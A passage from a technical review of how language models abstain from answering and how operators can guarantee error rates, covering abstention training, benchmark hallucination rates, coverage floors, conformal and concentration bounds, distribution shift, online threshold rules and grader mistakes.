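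Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess. This shows how many abstentions avoided a wrong answer and how many withheld a correct one. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini abstained on 64% of the questions it would have answered wrong and 19% of those it would have answered right, a gap of 44 points when calculated before rounding. Abstaining at random would produce a gap of zero.

The table compares I-CALM with a threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage.

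| Model | Coverage | Selective risk, I-CALM | Selective risk, threshold | Gap, I-CALM | Gap, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 44 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 38 | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 49 | 28 |

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM widened the gap by an average of 28.7%. Most of this comes from Llama 3 8B, an old, small model whose gap grew by 78%. GPT-5 mini did slightly better with the outside threshold.

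Removing the announced rewards raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 76% and its selective risk from 36% to 43%. About two thirds of the extra answers were therefore wrong, so the rewards had led the model to abstain mostly on questions it would have answered incorrectly. But across all the prompts the researchers tried, the results lay close to a single curve on which more abstention went with lower risk. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the prompts changed only the threshold for answering and left the model's ranking of questions the same.

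In a version of the prompt without the principles, raising the announced penalty for a mistake from 1 to 100 points should have moved the model's threshold for answering above 0.99, but selective risk hardly changed, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. GPT-5 mini responded far more to the reward for abstaining, though still not rationally. With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the best policy is never to answer, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

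### Frontier models in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that provides the best public record of how often leading models abstain. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, which implies a confidence threshold of 0.50 for answering. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, reported at launch that leading models scored only slightly above zero.

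Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a harder version that leaves out the questions that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, its top scores were 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

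This hallucination rate, unlike the one Zhang and colleagues discuss, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. A model that never abstains scores close to 100%, and one that abstains on every question it would get wrong scores zero.

A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of zero. Suppose a model would get 60% of questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 90% of them at random. It then gets 6% right and 4% wrong. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't get right, is 4/94, or about 4%. The rate doesn't penalize the model for withholding answers it would have got right. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters,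 far fewer than the leading models have.

If partly correct answers are ignored, the published scores together imply that Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and got 7% of those wrong, while Fable 5.1 answered about 90% and got 24% of those wrong.

Carbon can't be abstaining at random. If it were, it would get about 93% of all the questions right by answering everything, and no model on the leaderboard gets more than 68%. If 68% is the most Carbon could reach, it would have been right on at most a quarter of the questions it declined. This is good evidence that a frontier model can judge its own knowledge, though not that Carbon judges better than Fable 5.1. Fable might have a similar error rate if it gave only the 63% of its answers it was most confident in, and the leaderboard doesn't compare models that answer the same share of questions. The figures also don't show whether Carbon's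 judgement came from abstention training.

### What defenders of abstention training can reply

Defenders can point out that users care about the total number of wrong answers, whichever ability prevents them. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with external selection on the untrained models. TruthRL's average selective risk was 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for semantic entropy, and TruthRL had the lower risk in eight of the nine combinations.

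TruthRL also performed about as well as accuracy training followed by a probe on two of the three models. Across all three models and the three abstention rewards, the probe won 17 of 27 comparisons, with an average advantage of 1.5 points. That advantage came from Qwen3 8B, the only model built to reason at length, where the probe won all nine comparisons. On the other two models, TruthRL won ten of 18 and had a slightly lower average risk. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL beat the probe with every reward, by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

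TruthRL takes less computation to run than semantic entropy, which needed ten extra answers to each question and a comparison of their meanings. Training achieved equally good judgement with a single reply. TruthRL's advantage over a probe is smaller because a probe adds almost no computation. However, fitting a probe requires graded answers and access to the model's activations.

The two approaches can be combined. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers given by Qwen3 8B after TruthRL training and used it to withhold some of them. At low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination sometimes had a lower risk than accuracy training with a probe. Its risk was higher near the coverage of TruthRL alone, and it could not exceed that coverage because the model had given no answers to the questions it declined.

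Terven and colleagues caution that their inconclusive results don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning. They trained each model on only 504 questions, but the selector on 2,000. They also note that when every reply in a group is an answer rather than an abstention, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. A model that seldom abstains at the start therefore gets little information about the threshold. Che and colleagues add that TruthRL's standard rewards already imply a threshold of 0.50, so a flaw that moves every threshold to 0.50 would not harm it. The flaw would still be a problem for an operator who needs a threshold of 0.90.

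## How much coverage an error guarantee costs

Keeping selective risk below a target reduces coverage, whether the model learns to abstain or an engineer sets a threshold outside it. Some of the lost coverage is due to the model's mistakes, and no method of choosing which answers to release can recover it. The rest depends on how well the confidence score ranks the answers, how many graded examples the operator has, and how precisely the score reflects the probability that an answer is correct.

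### The floor

Suppose a model would get a share μ of all questions wrong if it answered everything. The operator wants at most a share α of the given answers to be wrong, and the system answers a share c of the questions. If μ is above α, three steps give the least it must abstain:

1. Released errors make up at most αc of all questions.
2. Withheld errors make up at most 1 − c of all questions, because the system withholds only that many answers.
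3. Every error is either released or withheld, so μ ≤ αc + (1 − c).

Rearranging gives

1 − c ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The ten-question example had a base risk of 40%. With a target of 10%, the system must leave at least 0.30/0.90, or one third, of the questions unanswered, which means at least four of the ten.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the floor for five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At a 10% error target, the floor averages 38% for TriviaQA, where the models got 44% of questions wrong, and 78% for Natural Questions, where they got 80% wrong. Kotte counted an answer as right only if it matched the answer key exactly, so some errors may have been right answers in different words.

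Larger models have lower floors, though on hard questions the floor falls slowly as model size increases. The table gives Kotte's figures for four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024, at the same 10% target.

| Parameters | TriviaQA: base risk | TriviaQA: floor | Natural Questions: base risk | Natural Questions: floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 55% | 50% | 84% | 82% |
| 7 billion | 45% | 39% | 81% | 79% |
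| 14 billion | 34% | 27% | 75% | 72% |
| 72 billion | 27% | 19% | 70% | 67% |

The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for Gemini 4 Carbon, which declined about 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions and got 7% of its answers wrong. If it could have got at most 68% of all the questions right, the highest accuracy of any model tested, it had to decline at least 27% of them to keep its selective risk at 7%. On that assumption, it declined at most about ten percentage points more than it needed to.

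The floor is slightly lower, at μ − α, if the operator instead limits the joint error rate, which is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. For TriviaQA, that floor is 34%. Both floors depend on the model's current answers, so training that makes the model more accurate lowers them. With α at 10%, each extra point of accuracy lowers the floor for selective risk by about 1.1 points.

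### What imperfect ranking adds

A system reaches the floor only if its confidence score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In the ten-question example, a perfect ranking would let the system answer six questions at a 10% target. The actual ranking lets it answer two, because the third most confident answer, C, is wrong. If C were ranked last, the system could answer five.

A short formula separates the two costs. Let T be the share of the model's right answers that pass the threshold when selective risk is exactly α. These answers make up T(1 − μ) of all questions and 1 − α of the answers given, so

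c = T × (1 − μ)/(1 − α).

The fraction is the highest coverage that the floor allows, and imperfect ranking multiplies it by T. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that T comes directly from the score's ROC curve. T is the share of right answers that pass at the point on the curve where the share of wrong answers that pass equals T × α(1 − μ)/(μ(1 − α)).

The next table applies this to a model with Kotte's average base risk on TriviaQA and a target of 10%, with the scores of right and wrong answers assumed to follow bell curves of equal width.

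| AUROC of the score | Right answers released | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 55% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 43% |
| 0.80 | 29% | 18% |
| 0.70 | 3% | 2% |

At this target, an AUROC of 0.80 means withholding seven in ten right answers. The best of Kotte's scores on TriviaQA, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's main answer, had an average AUROC of 0.82. By the same calculation, it would allow about 22% coverage. Of the 78% of questions left unanswered, the floor accounts for 38 points and imperfect ranking for 40. These figures suggest that the difficulty of a guarantee depends about as much on the score as on the base risk and the target, although Kotte concludes that it depends on those two and not on the score.

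Combining several scores raised the AUROC by an average of only 0.004, and no combination met a target that every individual score had missed.

Coverage can also fall abruptly as the error target gets stricter. In an early run, before Kotte corrected the search for thresholds, Qwen2.5-14B answered 65% of TriviaQA questions with a 15% target but only 1% with a 10% target. The floor rose by only about four points between the two targets. This may be because agreement among ten samples can take only eleven values, so an operator who uses it can't make the threshold just slightly stricter.

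Xu, Wu and colleagues found that imperfect ranking reduced coverage similarly in models that describe images. They took 1,440 claims that an object was in a picture, half of them true, and scored each with LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. The score was the drop in the claim's probability when they replaced the picture with a black image. At an error rate of 5%, the system could assert only 18% of the claims, including about a third of the true ones. It could have asserted 53% if the score had ranked every true claim above every false one.

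That 18% coverage comes with no error guarantee, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same claims they used to measure the error rate. On another set of 3,000 claims, coverage was 14% with a guarantee at 90% confidence. A set in which half the claims are false is also harder than ordinary use. When LLaVA wrote its own captions, 20.6% of the object mentions the researchers checked were false. Even then, guaranteed coverage was only 24% at a 10% error target, where the floor would allow 88%, and zero at a 5% target.

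One remedy is to gather more evidence before abstaining. If the first score is borderline, the system zooms in on parts of the picture and keeps the highest score from any view. At a 10% error target, this raised guaranteed coverage from 23% to 32% on the object claims and from 24% to 34% on the captions. The operator has to recalibrate the threshold on the new scores, because zooming raises the scores of false claims too. With the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 trials.

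Some of the shortfall would remain even if the score gave the exact probability that each answer is right. Suppose this probability, p, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a model's questions. The base risk is 50%, and at a 10% target the floor would allow 56% coverage. But even with every p known exactly, the model could answer only the questions with p above 0.80, which is 20% coverage. The other 36 points are lost because knowing that an answer has a 70% chance of being right doesn't reveal whether it is right.

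Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, distinguish this unpredictability from ranking error. They measure ranking error at a given coverage by comparing the average true chance of a right answer in two groups, the questions with the highest chances and the questions that the score selects. By this measure, a system that scores each question by its true p has no ranking error, although it is 36 points short of the floor's limit. In their experiments, methods that used features of the input improved the ranking more than methods that only rescaled the scores.

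*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) proposes that coverage can be at most √κ/(1 − 2α), where α is the target risk and κ is the information, in nats, that the score carries about whether an answer is right. If right and wrong answers are equally likely, 0.69 nats is enough to tell them apart with certainty. The limit is wrong as stated, because it is zero when the score carries no information, yet a model that is right on 98% of questions can answer all of them at a selective risk of 2% without using a score.

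The proof assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common. Under that assumption, standard inequalities give a stricter limit of √(κ/2)/(1 − 2α). A score with 0.1 nats of information would then allow at most 23% coverage at a selective risk of 2%.

### Leaving room for luck in calibration

So far we have assumed that the operator knows the system's true selective risk. An operator who estimates it from graded answers might draw a sample with unusually few errors, so the observed risk must be lower than the target. With Kotte's version of Hoeffding's bound, certifying a risk of 10% at 90% confidence requires an observed risk of at most 6.1% on 1,000 accepted answers, or 1.3% on 200. This version guards against both overestimating and underestimating the risk. An upper limit only requires guarding against underestimates, which would relax the requirements to 6.6% and 2.4%.

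Hoeffding's bound is loose because it ignores how much the results vary. Kotte compares it with two alternatives:

- The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance, which is small when nearly all answers are right, and adds a penalty of roughly 7/n for n answers at this confidence level.
- The betting bound imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the risk is below the target. Each right answer adds to the money and each wrong one takes some away. If the true risk is at or above the target, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units, so reaching ten units certifies the target.

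The table adds the exact binomial bound described earlier and shows what each bound requires for a 10% target at 90% confidence. The betting bound has no fixed limit in the middle columns because its result depends on the order of the answers.

| Bound | Mistakes allowed in 1,000 accepted answers | Mistakes allowed in 200 | Fewest accepted answers if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 61 | 2 | 150 |
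| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 6 | 71 |
| Betting | – | – | 49 |
| Exact binomial | 87 | 14 | 22 |

The amount of coverage lost to an error guarantee depends on the slope of the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a system has the exact chance of error for each question, and these chances are spread evenly from zero to one. If it answers only the share c of questions with the lowest chances of error, those chances run from zero to c, so its selective risk is c/2. Lowering the risk by one percentage point therefore lowers coverage by two.

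With no allowance for sampling error, this system answers 20% of questions at a 10% risk target. With 1,000 accepted answers, the exact bound requires an observed risk of at most 8.7%, which lowers coverage to 17%, and Hoeffding's bound lowers it to 12%. With 200 accepted answers, coverage falls to 14% under the exact bound and to less than 3% under Hoeffding's. To get those 200 accepted answers, the operator has to grade about 1,400 questions at 14% coverage and more than 7,000 at less than 3%. These figures assume that the observed risk equals the true risk. The observed risk varies from sample to sample, so an operator who wants to pass reliably needs a slightly larger margin below the 10% target.

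Kotte tested the three bounds on 716 configurations, each combining a model, a dataset, a confidence score and an error target of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. The datasets included multiple-choice exams and tasks such as extracting names from text. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 configurations, Bernstein's 72 and the betting bound 80.

The better bounds helped mostly where the task was already easy. Losses varied widely in 628 of the configurations, and the betting bound certified only eight of those, compared with four for Hoeffding's bound. Most of the certified configurations were among the other 88. The easiest task, extracting data fields from text, had an average base risk of 3%.

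At looser targets, Hoeffding's bound certifies more configurations than Bernstein's. With a 30% target, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179, the betting bound 41, and Bernstein's 35. When the observed risk is about 20%, the variance is too high for Bernstein's bound to make up for its fixed penalty, at least in samples of a few hundred.

Kotte also tried the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is based partly on the binomial distribution. It certified 94 of the 716 configurations, including all those that the other three bounds certified. For answers that are either right or wrong, the exact binomial bound is always at least as tight as Hoeffding–Bentkus, so an operator who grades short factual answers has little reason to use a looser bound. The other bounds are useful when answers can earn partial credit.

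Testing more options also reduces coverage. Xu, Wu and colleagues chose among 17 thresholds in their simplest system, and among 119 combinations of threshold and zooming rule in the system that looked again. With a 5% error target and the Bonferroni correction, a system needs at least 101 accepted answers to pass when there are 17 options, and at least 139 when there are 119. Applying the larger correction to the simple system cut its coverage from 14% to 4%. The system that looked again reached only 6%, so at this target, testing more options lowered coverage by more than the extra evidence raised it.

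Raising the confidence level has a fairly small effect by comparison. Going from 90% to 99% confidence doubles the smallest error-free sample that can support a 10% error target, from 22 answers to 44. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that the same change lowered coverage only from 23% to 19% in one version of their system.

### When the model misjudges its chances

The noisy-reading model includes a random error of typical size σ. This error is one source of ranking error, so the coverage lost to ranking error includes the coverage lost to it.

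Suppose again that p is spread evenly, and that the system answers when its estimate is above 0.5. Without noise, it answers half the questions and gets 75% of them right. With σ = 0.1, it still answers half, but gets 74% right. The loss is small because the questions it answers but should have skipped have only slightly lower p than the ones they replace.

A formula shows how this loss grows. If the cut-off is a distance a below 1, coverage is about a and selective risk is about

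(a² + σ²)/(2a).

At a = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the approximation gives a risk of 26%. To bring the risk back to 25%, the operator has to raise the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.52, which lowers coverage from 50% to 48%. The approximation works while the cut-off is at least a few σ below 1. The table, which uses the full calculation, shows that noise reduces coverage much more at strict targets.

| Target for selective risk | Coverage without noise | Coverage with σ = 0.1 |
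|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 48% |
| 10% | 20% | 14% |
| 5% | 10% | 1.5% |

In the last row, the threshold has to be about 1.07, which is possible only if estimates can exceed 1. With scores capped at 1, even the strictest threshold would leave a risk of about 6%, so the system would have to abstain on everything. Protecting an average limit from noise therefore sacrifices little coverage only if the noise is small compared with the tolerated risk.

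The costs accumulate quickly. The next table builds them up for the same evenly spread questions and a target of 10%.

| What limits the system | Highest coverage |
|---|---|
| Floor only | 56% |
| Chance: the system knows p but not which answers are right | 20% |
| Noise of σ = 0.1 in its estimate of p | 14% |
| Exact bound with 1,000 accepted answers | 10% |

Most of the loss in this example comes from questions with intermediate values of p. The loss due to chance would be far smaller if p were close to 0 or 1 for nearly every question. The order of the rows also affects how much of the loss appears to come from each cause.

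### A limit for each question

All these guarantees limit the average error rate, and limiting the chance of error on each question reduces coverage further. The model with a 95% chance of being right on half its questions and an 85% chance on the others can answer all of them under a 10% limit on average error, but only half of them if the limit applies to each answer.

Noise in the estimates further reduces coverage when the error limit applies to each question. With the threshold again at 0.5 and σ = 0.1, suppose the system answers whenever its estimate is above 0.5. In about 40 of every 1,000 questions, it will answer even though its true chance of being correct is below 0.5.

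The operator can make such answers rare by adding a buffer, a margin for error in the sense used earlier. If the cut-off rises by two σ, to 0.7, the system answers a question at p = 0.5 only 2.3% of the time, and questions with a lower p less often. Fewer than one in 1,000 of all questions are then answered despite having p below 0.5. Coverage falls from 50% to 30%.

The buffer lowers coverage by about 2σ, or 20 points here, while correcting the average for noise lowered it by only two points. The buffer also makes the system less useful on average. Scored with τ = 0.5, the system averages 0.10 points per question with the buffer and 0.12 without it, because most of the questions it now skips were worth answering.

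Any buffer may be impractical for a noisier model. Matching GPT-4o's gradual shift from abstaining to answering took a σ of about 0.32. With that much noise, a two-σ buffer would put the cut-off at 1.14, and the system would almost never answer.

The buffer also works only if the errors in the estimate are random and the operator knows their size. It protects against errors near the cut-off, but a question that the model always gets wrong with a confidence of 0.95 would pass the buffered cut-off of 0.7 as easily as the original one.

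Conformal methods avoid assumptions about the shape of the errors, but they can't provide a guarantee for each question either. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, distinguish guarantees that hold on average over a population from guarantees for a given individual. Exact guarantees for individuals are impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) explains that when inputs vary continuously, a method designed to provide one anyway has to make predictions too broad to be useful. The equivalent for a system that gives single answers is to abstain.

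Suppose one question in 100,000 belongs to a group that the model always gets wrong with high confidence. A calibration set of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The operator would then see the same results as if the group didn't exist, and would choose the same threshold. To rule out answering a question from any such group, the system would have to abstain on everything.

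Estimating p for a new question runs into the same obstacle, because p is the average of a right-or-wrong result for that question. Medarametla and Candès (2021) prove a related limit for medians in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*. Without assumptions, estimating the median outcome for a particular case is as hard as predicting the outcome itself. Running the model again on the new question doesn't remove the obstacle, because a model can repeat a wrong answer.

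A guarantee for each topic is a workable compromise if the operator fixes the topics in advance and has enough graded answers in each. With one threshold and a 10% error target at 90% confidence, a single overall guarantee requires 22 accepted answers without a mistake. For the 42 topics in AA-Omniscience, the Bonferroni correction raises this to 58 per topic, or 2,436 in total. Each guarantee still covers only the average error rate within its topic.

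## Whether the guarantee holds when the questions or the grading change

The coverage figures so far assume that future questions resemble the calibration questions and that the grades on the calibration answers are correct. Either assumption can fail even if the model, confidence score and threshold stay the same.

### The same score on harder questions

Suppose a threshold lets through 60% of a model's right answers and 4% of its wrong ones. The table shows the results of applying it to 1,000 calibration questions and then to 1,000 harder ones.

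| | Calibration questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 800 |
| Right answers that pass | 360 | 120 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 16 | 32 |
| Chance that a passing answer is right | 96% | 79% |

The score separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both sets, so its AUROC can stay the same. But a larger share of the answers in the harder set are wrong, so selective risk rises from about 4% to 21%.

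The score can also get worse at screening out wrong answers. If the harder questions covered more subjects on which the model is confidently wrong, 8% of its wrong answers might pass instead of 4%. Selective risk would then be 64/184, or 35%. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA had both problems on NQ-Open.

A change in the mix of easy and hard questions can by itself break a guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) divided multiple-choice questions into groups and then changed the groups' proportions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of their trials.

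*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calibrated partly on two extra datasets that stood in for unfamiliar questions, to prepare for such changes. The models chose from fixed lists of options, and the tests changed the subject, the frequency of each answer or the list itself. The error rate exceeded a 10% limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with a learned confidence score, and in 5 to 15 with the probability of the chosen option. The researchers acknowledge that no method can guarantee an error rate for unseen changes.

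As a remedy, Saeed and colleagues tried lowering the confidence score for questions unlike the calibration set, but they dropped this method because unfamiliar questions are sometimes easy. Some knowledge questions also closely resembled the calibration data but still got confident wrong answers.

### Moving a threshold between datasets

Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, with a 10% limit on selective risk. Two of the three transfers went from finding names in news articles to finding them in social media posts or Wikipedia, and the third went from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. Fixed thresholds failed to meet the limit in 14 of the 16 runs across the models. The other two runs met it by answering almost nothing.

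The table gives the results for the third move, along with those for a threshold that a program adjusted after every question.

| Model | Base risk on Natural Questions | Selective risk, fixed threshold | Selective risk, adjusted threshold | Abstention, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 56% | 77% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 52% | 79% | 17% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 39% | 34% | 91% |
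| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 44% | 73% | 8% |

The adjusted thresholds also missed the limit in 14 of the 16 runs, whichever of seven step sizes Kotte used. To see why, it helps to start with how such a rule should work. After each question, the program sets

new threshold = old threshold + γ(e − α),

where γ is the step size, α is the target, and e is 1 if the system has just released a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a released error raises the threshold by 0.009. A right answer or an abstention lowers it by 0.001.

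The threshold stays level only if there are nine other questions for every released error. Because the threshold can't leave the range of the scores, the average of e must approach α over time, whatever questions arrive. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold never reaches either limit, the gap between the average of e and α after T questions is at most 1/(γT), or one percentage point after 10,000 questions.

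But those nine other questions include abstentions, so the rule controls the joint error rate, which is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. The selective risk, which is the error rate among answered questions only, ends up near α divided by coverage. With a 10% target, a system that answers a quarter of its questions gets about 40% of those answers wrong.

Kotte's paper prints the rule with the opposite sign, γ(α − e), although the system answers when its score is above the threshold. Under the printed rule, an error lowers the threshold, so the system answers more and makes more errors, while an abstention raises it, so the system abstains more. The results look as if the threshold kept moving in one direction or the other. In 12 of the 16 runs, the system abstained on at most 10% or at least 90% of the questions. With Qwen2.5-14B, adjusting the threshold raised selective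 risk from 44% to 73%. These runs are therefore poor evidence about a correctly signed rule, though such a rule would still control the joint error rate and not selective risk.

### A monitor that sees every grade

Kotte also tested a monitor that receives the grade of every answer, including those the system withholds. For each threshold, the monitor keeps an upper bound on the error rate among the answers so far that would have passed it. The bound accounts for being checked after every question. The system releases an answer only if it passes a threshold whose bound is currently below the limit.

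The monitor had no violations in the 16 runs because it released no answers. This was the right decision on the evidence, since the models got 40% to 84% of the new questions wrong and the measured error rate was not below 10% at any threshold. Kotte attributes the result to the minimum abstention rate, which was between 33% and 83% in these runs. That minimum would still have allowed some answers, so the weak ranking of the scores and the conservative bound must explain the remaining abstentions.

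The monitor did release answers when the task was easy enough. Qwen2.5-14B extracted data fields from 600 texts, and with a 10% limit on the error rate, the monitor released 388 of its answers, all correct. Under the monitor's formula, a threshold needs 212 graded answers without a mistake before its error bound falls to 10% at 90% confidence, which accounts for all 212 answers the monitor withheld. The exact bound for a single check needs only 22.

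### Learning only from released answers

Most systems in use can't have such a monitor, because nobody grades the answers they withhold. This problem is called "apple tasting", after a sorter who can tell whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies a formal version in which a learner repeatedly predicts 0 or 1 and gets feedback only when it predicts 1. For a model that can abstain, answering corresponds to predicting 1. A system that has become too cautious therefore gets little evidence that it could safely answer more.

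Some systems have the opposite problem and learn the correct answer only when they abstain. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) considers such a system, which passes a question on for further processing when it abstains. A company that sends these questions to human staff finds out which withheld answers were right, but doesn't notice its confident mistakes unless users complain.

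Kotte argues that a system with feedback only on released answers can't guarantee a limit on its selective risk if questions may change in any way. In the proof, an opponent makes the first released answer wrong. The selective risk is then 100%, so a system that must stay within its limit at every moment can never answer. However, the same opponent would defeat the monitor that sees every grade, by supplying easy questions until the monitor released an answer. The difficulty comes from guaranteeing a limit at every moment against arbitrary change, and full feedback doesn't remove it.

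Lee and colleagues make a weaker promise, which allows some excess errors at first. Their method treats 1,000 possible thresholds as competing options:

1. The system draws a threshold at random, favouring those with higher weights, and answers if its confidence score reaches that threshold.
2. The user approves or disapproves of the answer. A wrong answer costs about 1, an abstention costs about α, and a right answer costs nothing.
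3. The system lowers the weights of thresholds that would have been costly, then moves on to the next question.

One user response gives information about many thresholds. If the system releases an answer with a score of 0.80 and the user rejects it, every threshold up to 0.80 would have released the same mistake, so the system can lower all their weights. If the system abstains, every threshold above the score would also have abstained, but the system gets no information about the lower ones.

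The costs connect this procedure to selective risk. One of the 1,000 thresholds is so high that a system using it would always abstain, at a cost of αT over T questions. Suppose the method costs at most R more than the best single threshold would have cost. If it answers N questions, then, ignoring a small extra charge for abstaining,

errors + α(T − N) ≤ αT + R, and so errors ≤ αN + R.

The method can therefore make at most R more errors than its target allows. Lee and colleagues prove that R grows roughly like the square root of T, so the excess selective risk shrinks like 1/√T as long as the system keeps answering a sizable share of questions. The proof holds even when an opponent chooses each question after seeing all the system's earlier decisions.

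The guarantee tightens slowly as the number of questions grows. With a 10% target, 60,000 questions and 50% coverage, the formula limits selective risk only to about 20%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 11% would take about six million questions.

The experimental results were better than the formula requires. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, answered 60,000 questions drawn from TriviaQA and Natural Questions in varying proportions, with a 10% target.

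| Share from Natural Questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 8.7% |
| 60% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 13.8% |

Selective risk stayed at about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. The system met its target only when there were enough easy questions to offset the hard ones. In another test, a second model used the system's past decisions to choose questions meant to provoke errors. It began with only hard questions, which made the system abstain more, and later mixed in easy ones on which the system had low confidence. Selective risk stayed below the 20% target. In simulated conversations with a 10% target, selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without abstention.

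A stronger guarantee is possible if the questions change slowly. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proves a limit on selective risk that holds at every moment with high probability. This limit equals the target plus an allowance for change in the questions and a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. The operator has to know in advance how much change to allow for, and abstaining does not reduce the margin.

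### When the grader is wrong

Every method above relies on someone or something to decide which answers are right. Suppose an operator guarantees a selective risk of at most 5%, but 3% of the released answers are wrong and the grader passes them. The true risk can then reach

5% detected + 3% undetected = 8%.

To bring the true risk back under 5%, the operator has to limit detected errors to 2%. At 95% confidence, this requires an error-free calibration sample of at least 149 accepted answers, up from 59. A grader that passes 3% of the *wrong* answers would raise the true risk much less, to at most 5%/0.97, or about 5.2%.

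*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem in text-to-SQL, where a model translates a question into a database query. Benchmarks usually mark a query correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. This is lenient because queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. A stricter test runs both queries on dozens of databases and requires the results to match every time.

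The researchers used four models with 14 or 32 billion parameters and 508 questions. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and the confidence score was the share of usable queries in the largest group that returned the same result. They calibrated a threshold on half of the questions, using lenient grades, to keep the joint error rate at or below 10%. They then graded the answers to the other half by both the lenient standard and a stricter one, over 200 random divisions of the questions. The stricter grades raised the measured error rate by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points, depending on the model and how the researchers divided the questions.

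Two SQL experts then judged 1,028 answers from two of the models without seeing either grade. In 97.9% of cases, they agreed with each other on whether the answer was right. The table gives the joint error rate under each grading method.

| Model | Lenient grades | Stricter grades | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

A system that appeared to meet its 10% limit therefore gave wrong answers to 17% or 20% of all questions. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, was even higher wherever the system abstained. The stricter test could not safely replace the experts' grading, because it underestimated the error rate for one model and overestimated it for the other. The experts found mistakes in 15% to 18% of the answers that passed the test, and in only about 37% of those that failed.

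The reference queries were partly at fault. One question asked for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searched for the name in lower case, found nothing and returned an empty table, so a model that found the number got no credit. Liu and colleagues estimate from a separate expert audit that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query.

The choice of grader also affected which confidence scores looked good. Using the same databases to group a model's queries and to grade its answers inflated the confidence score's AUROC in all 16 comparisons. For XiYan-32B, grouping queries with the stricter databases appeared to improve the AUROC by 8.3 points under the stricter grades, but by only 1.5 under the experts' grades. The experts graded only one set of answers from each of two models, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to other tasks.

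Random grading mistakes have the opposite effect on a threshold. If a grader reverses a share ε of its grades at random and the true error rate is r, the apparent rate is

r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε = r + ε(1 − 2r).

If the true error rate and the rate of grading mistakes are both 5%, the apparent error rate is 9.5%, because there are many more right answers to mark wrong than wrong answers to mark right. The operator then sets a stricter threshold than necessary. *IntroConformal* (2026) tested this on a model that describes pictures, with a target error rate of 10%. The true error rate fell from 5.4% with clean labels to under 0.1% with 15% of the labels reversed.

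This kind of safety can be useless in practice. As long as the true error rate is below one half, the apparent rate can't fall below ε, so if a grader reverses 20% of its grades, a 10% target can be met only by luck. *SCOPE* (2026) tests models that judge which of two replies is better, and many of its set-ups answered almost nothing at that level of noise. *IntroConformal* warns that systematic mistakes, unlike random ones, could make the threshold too permissive.

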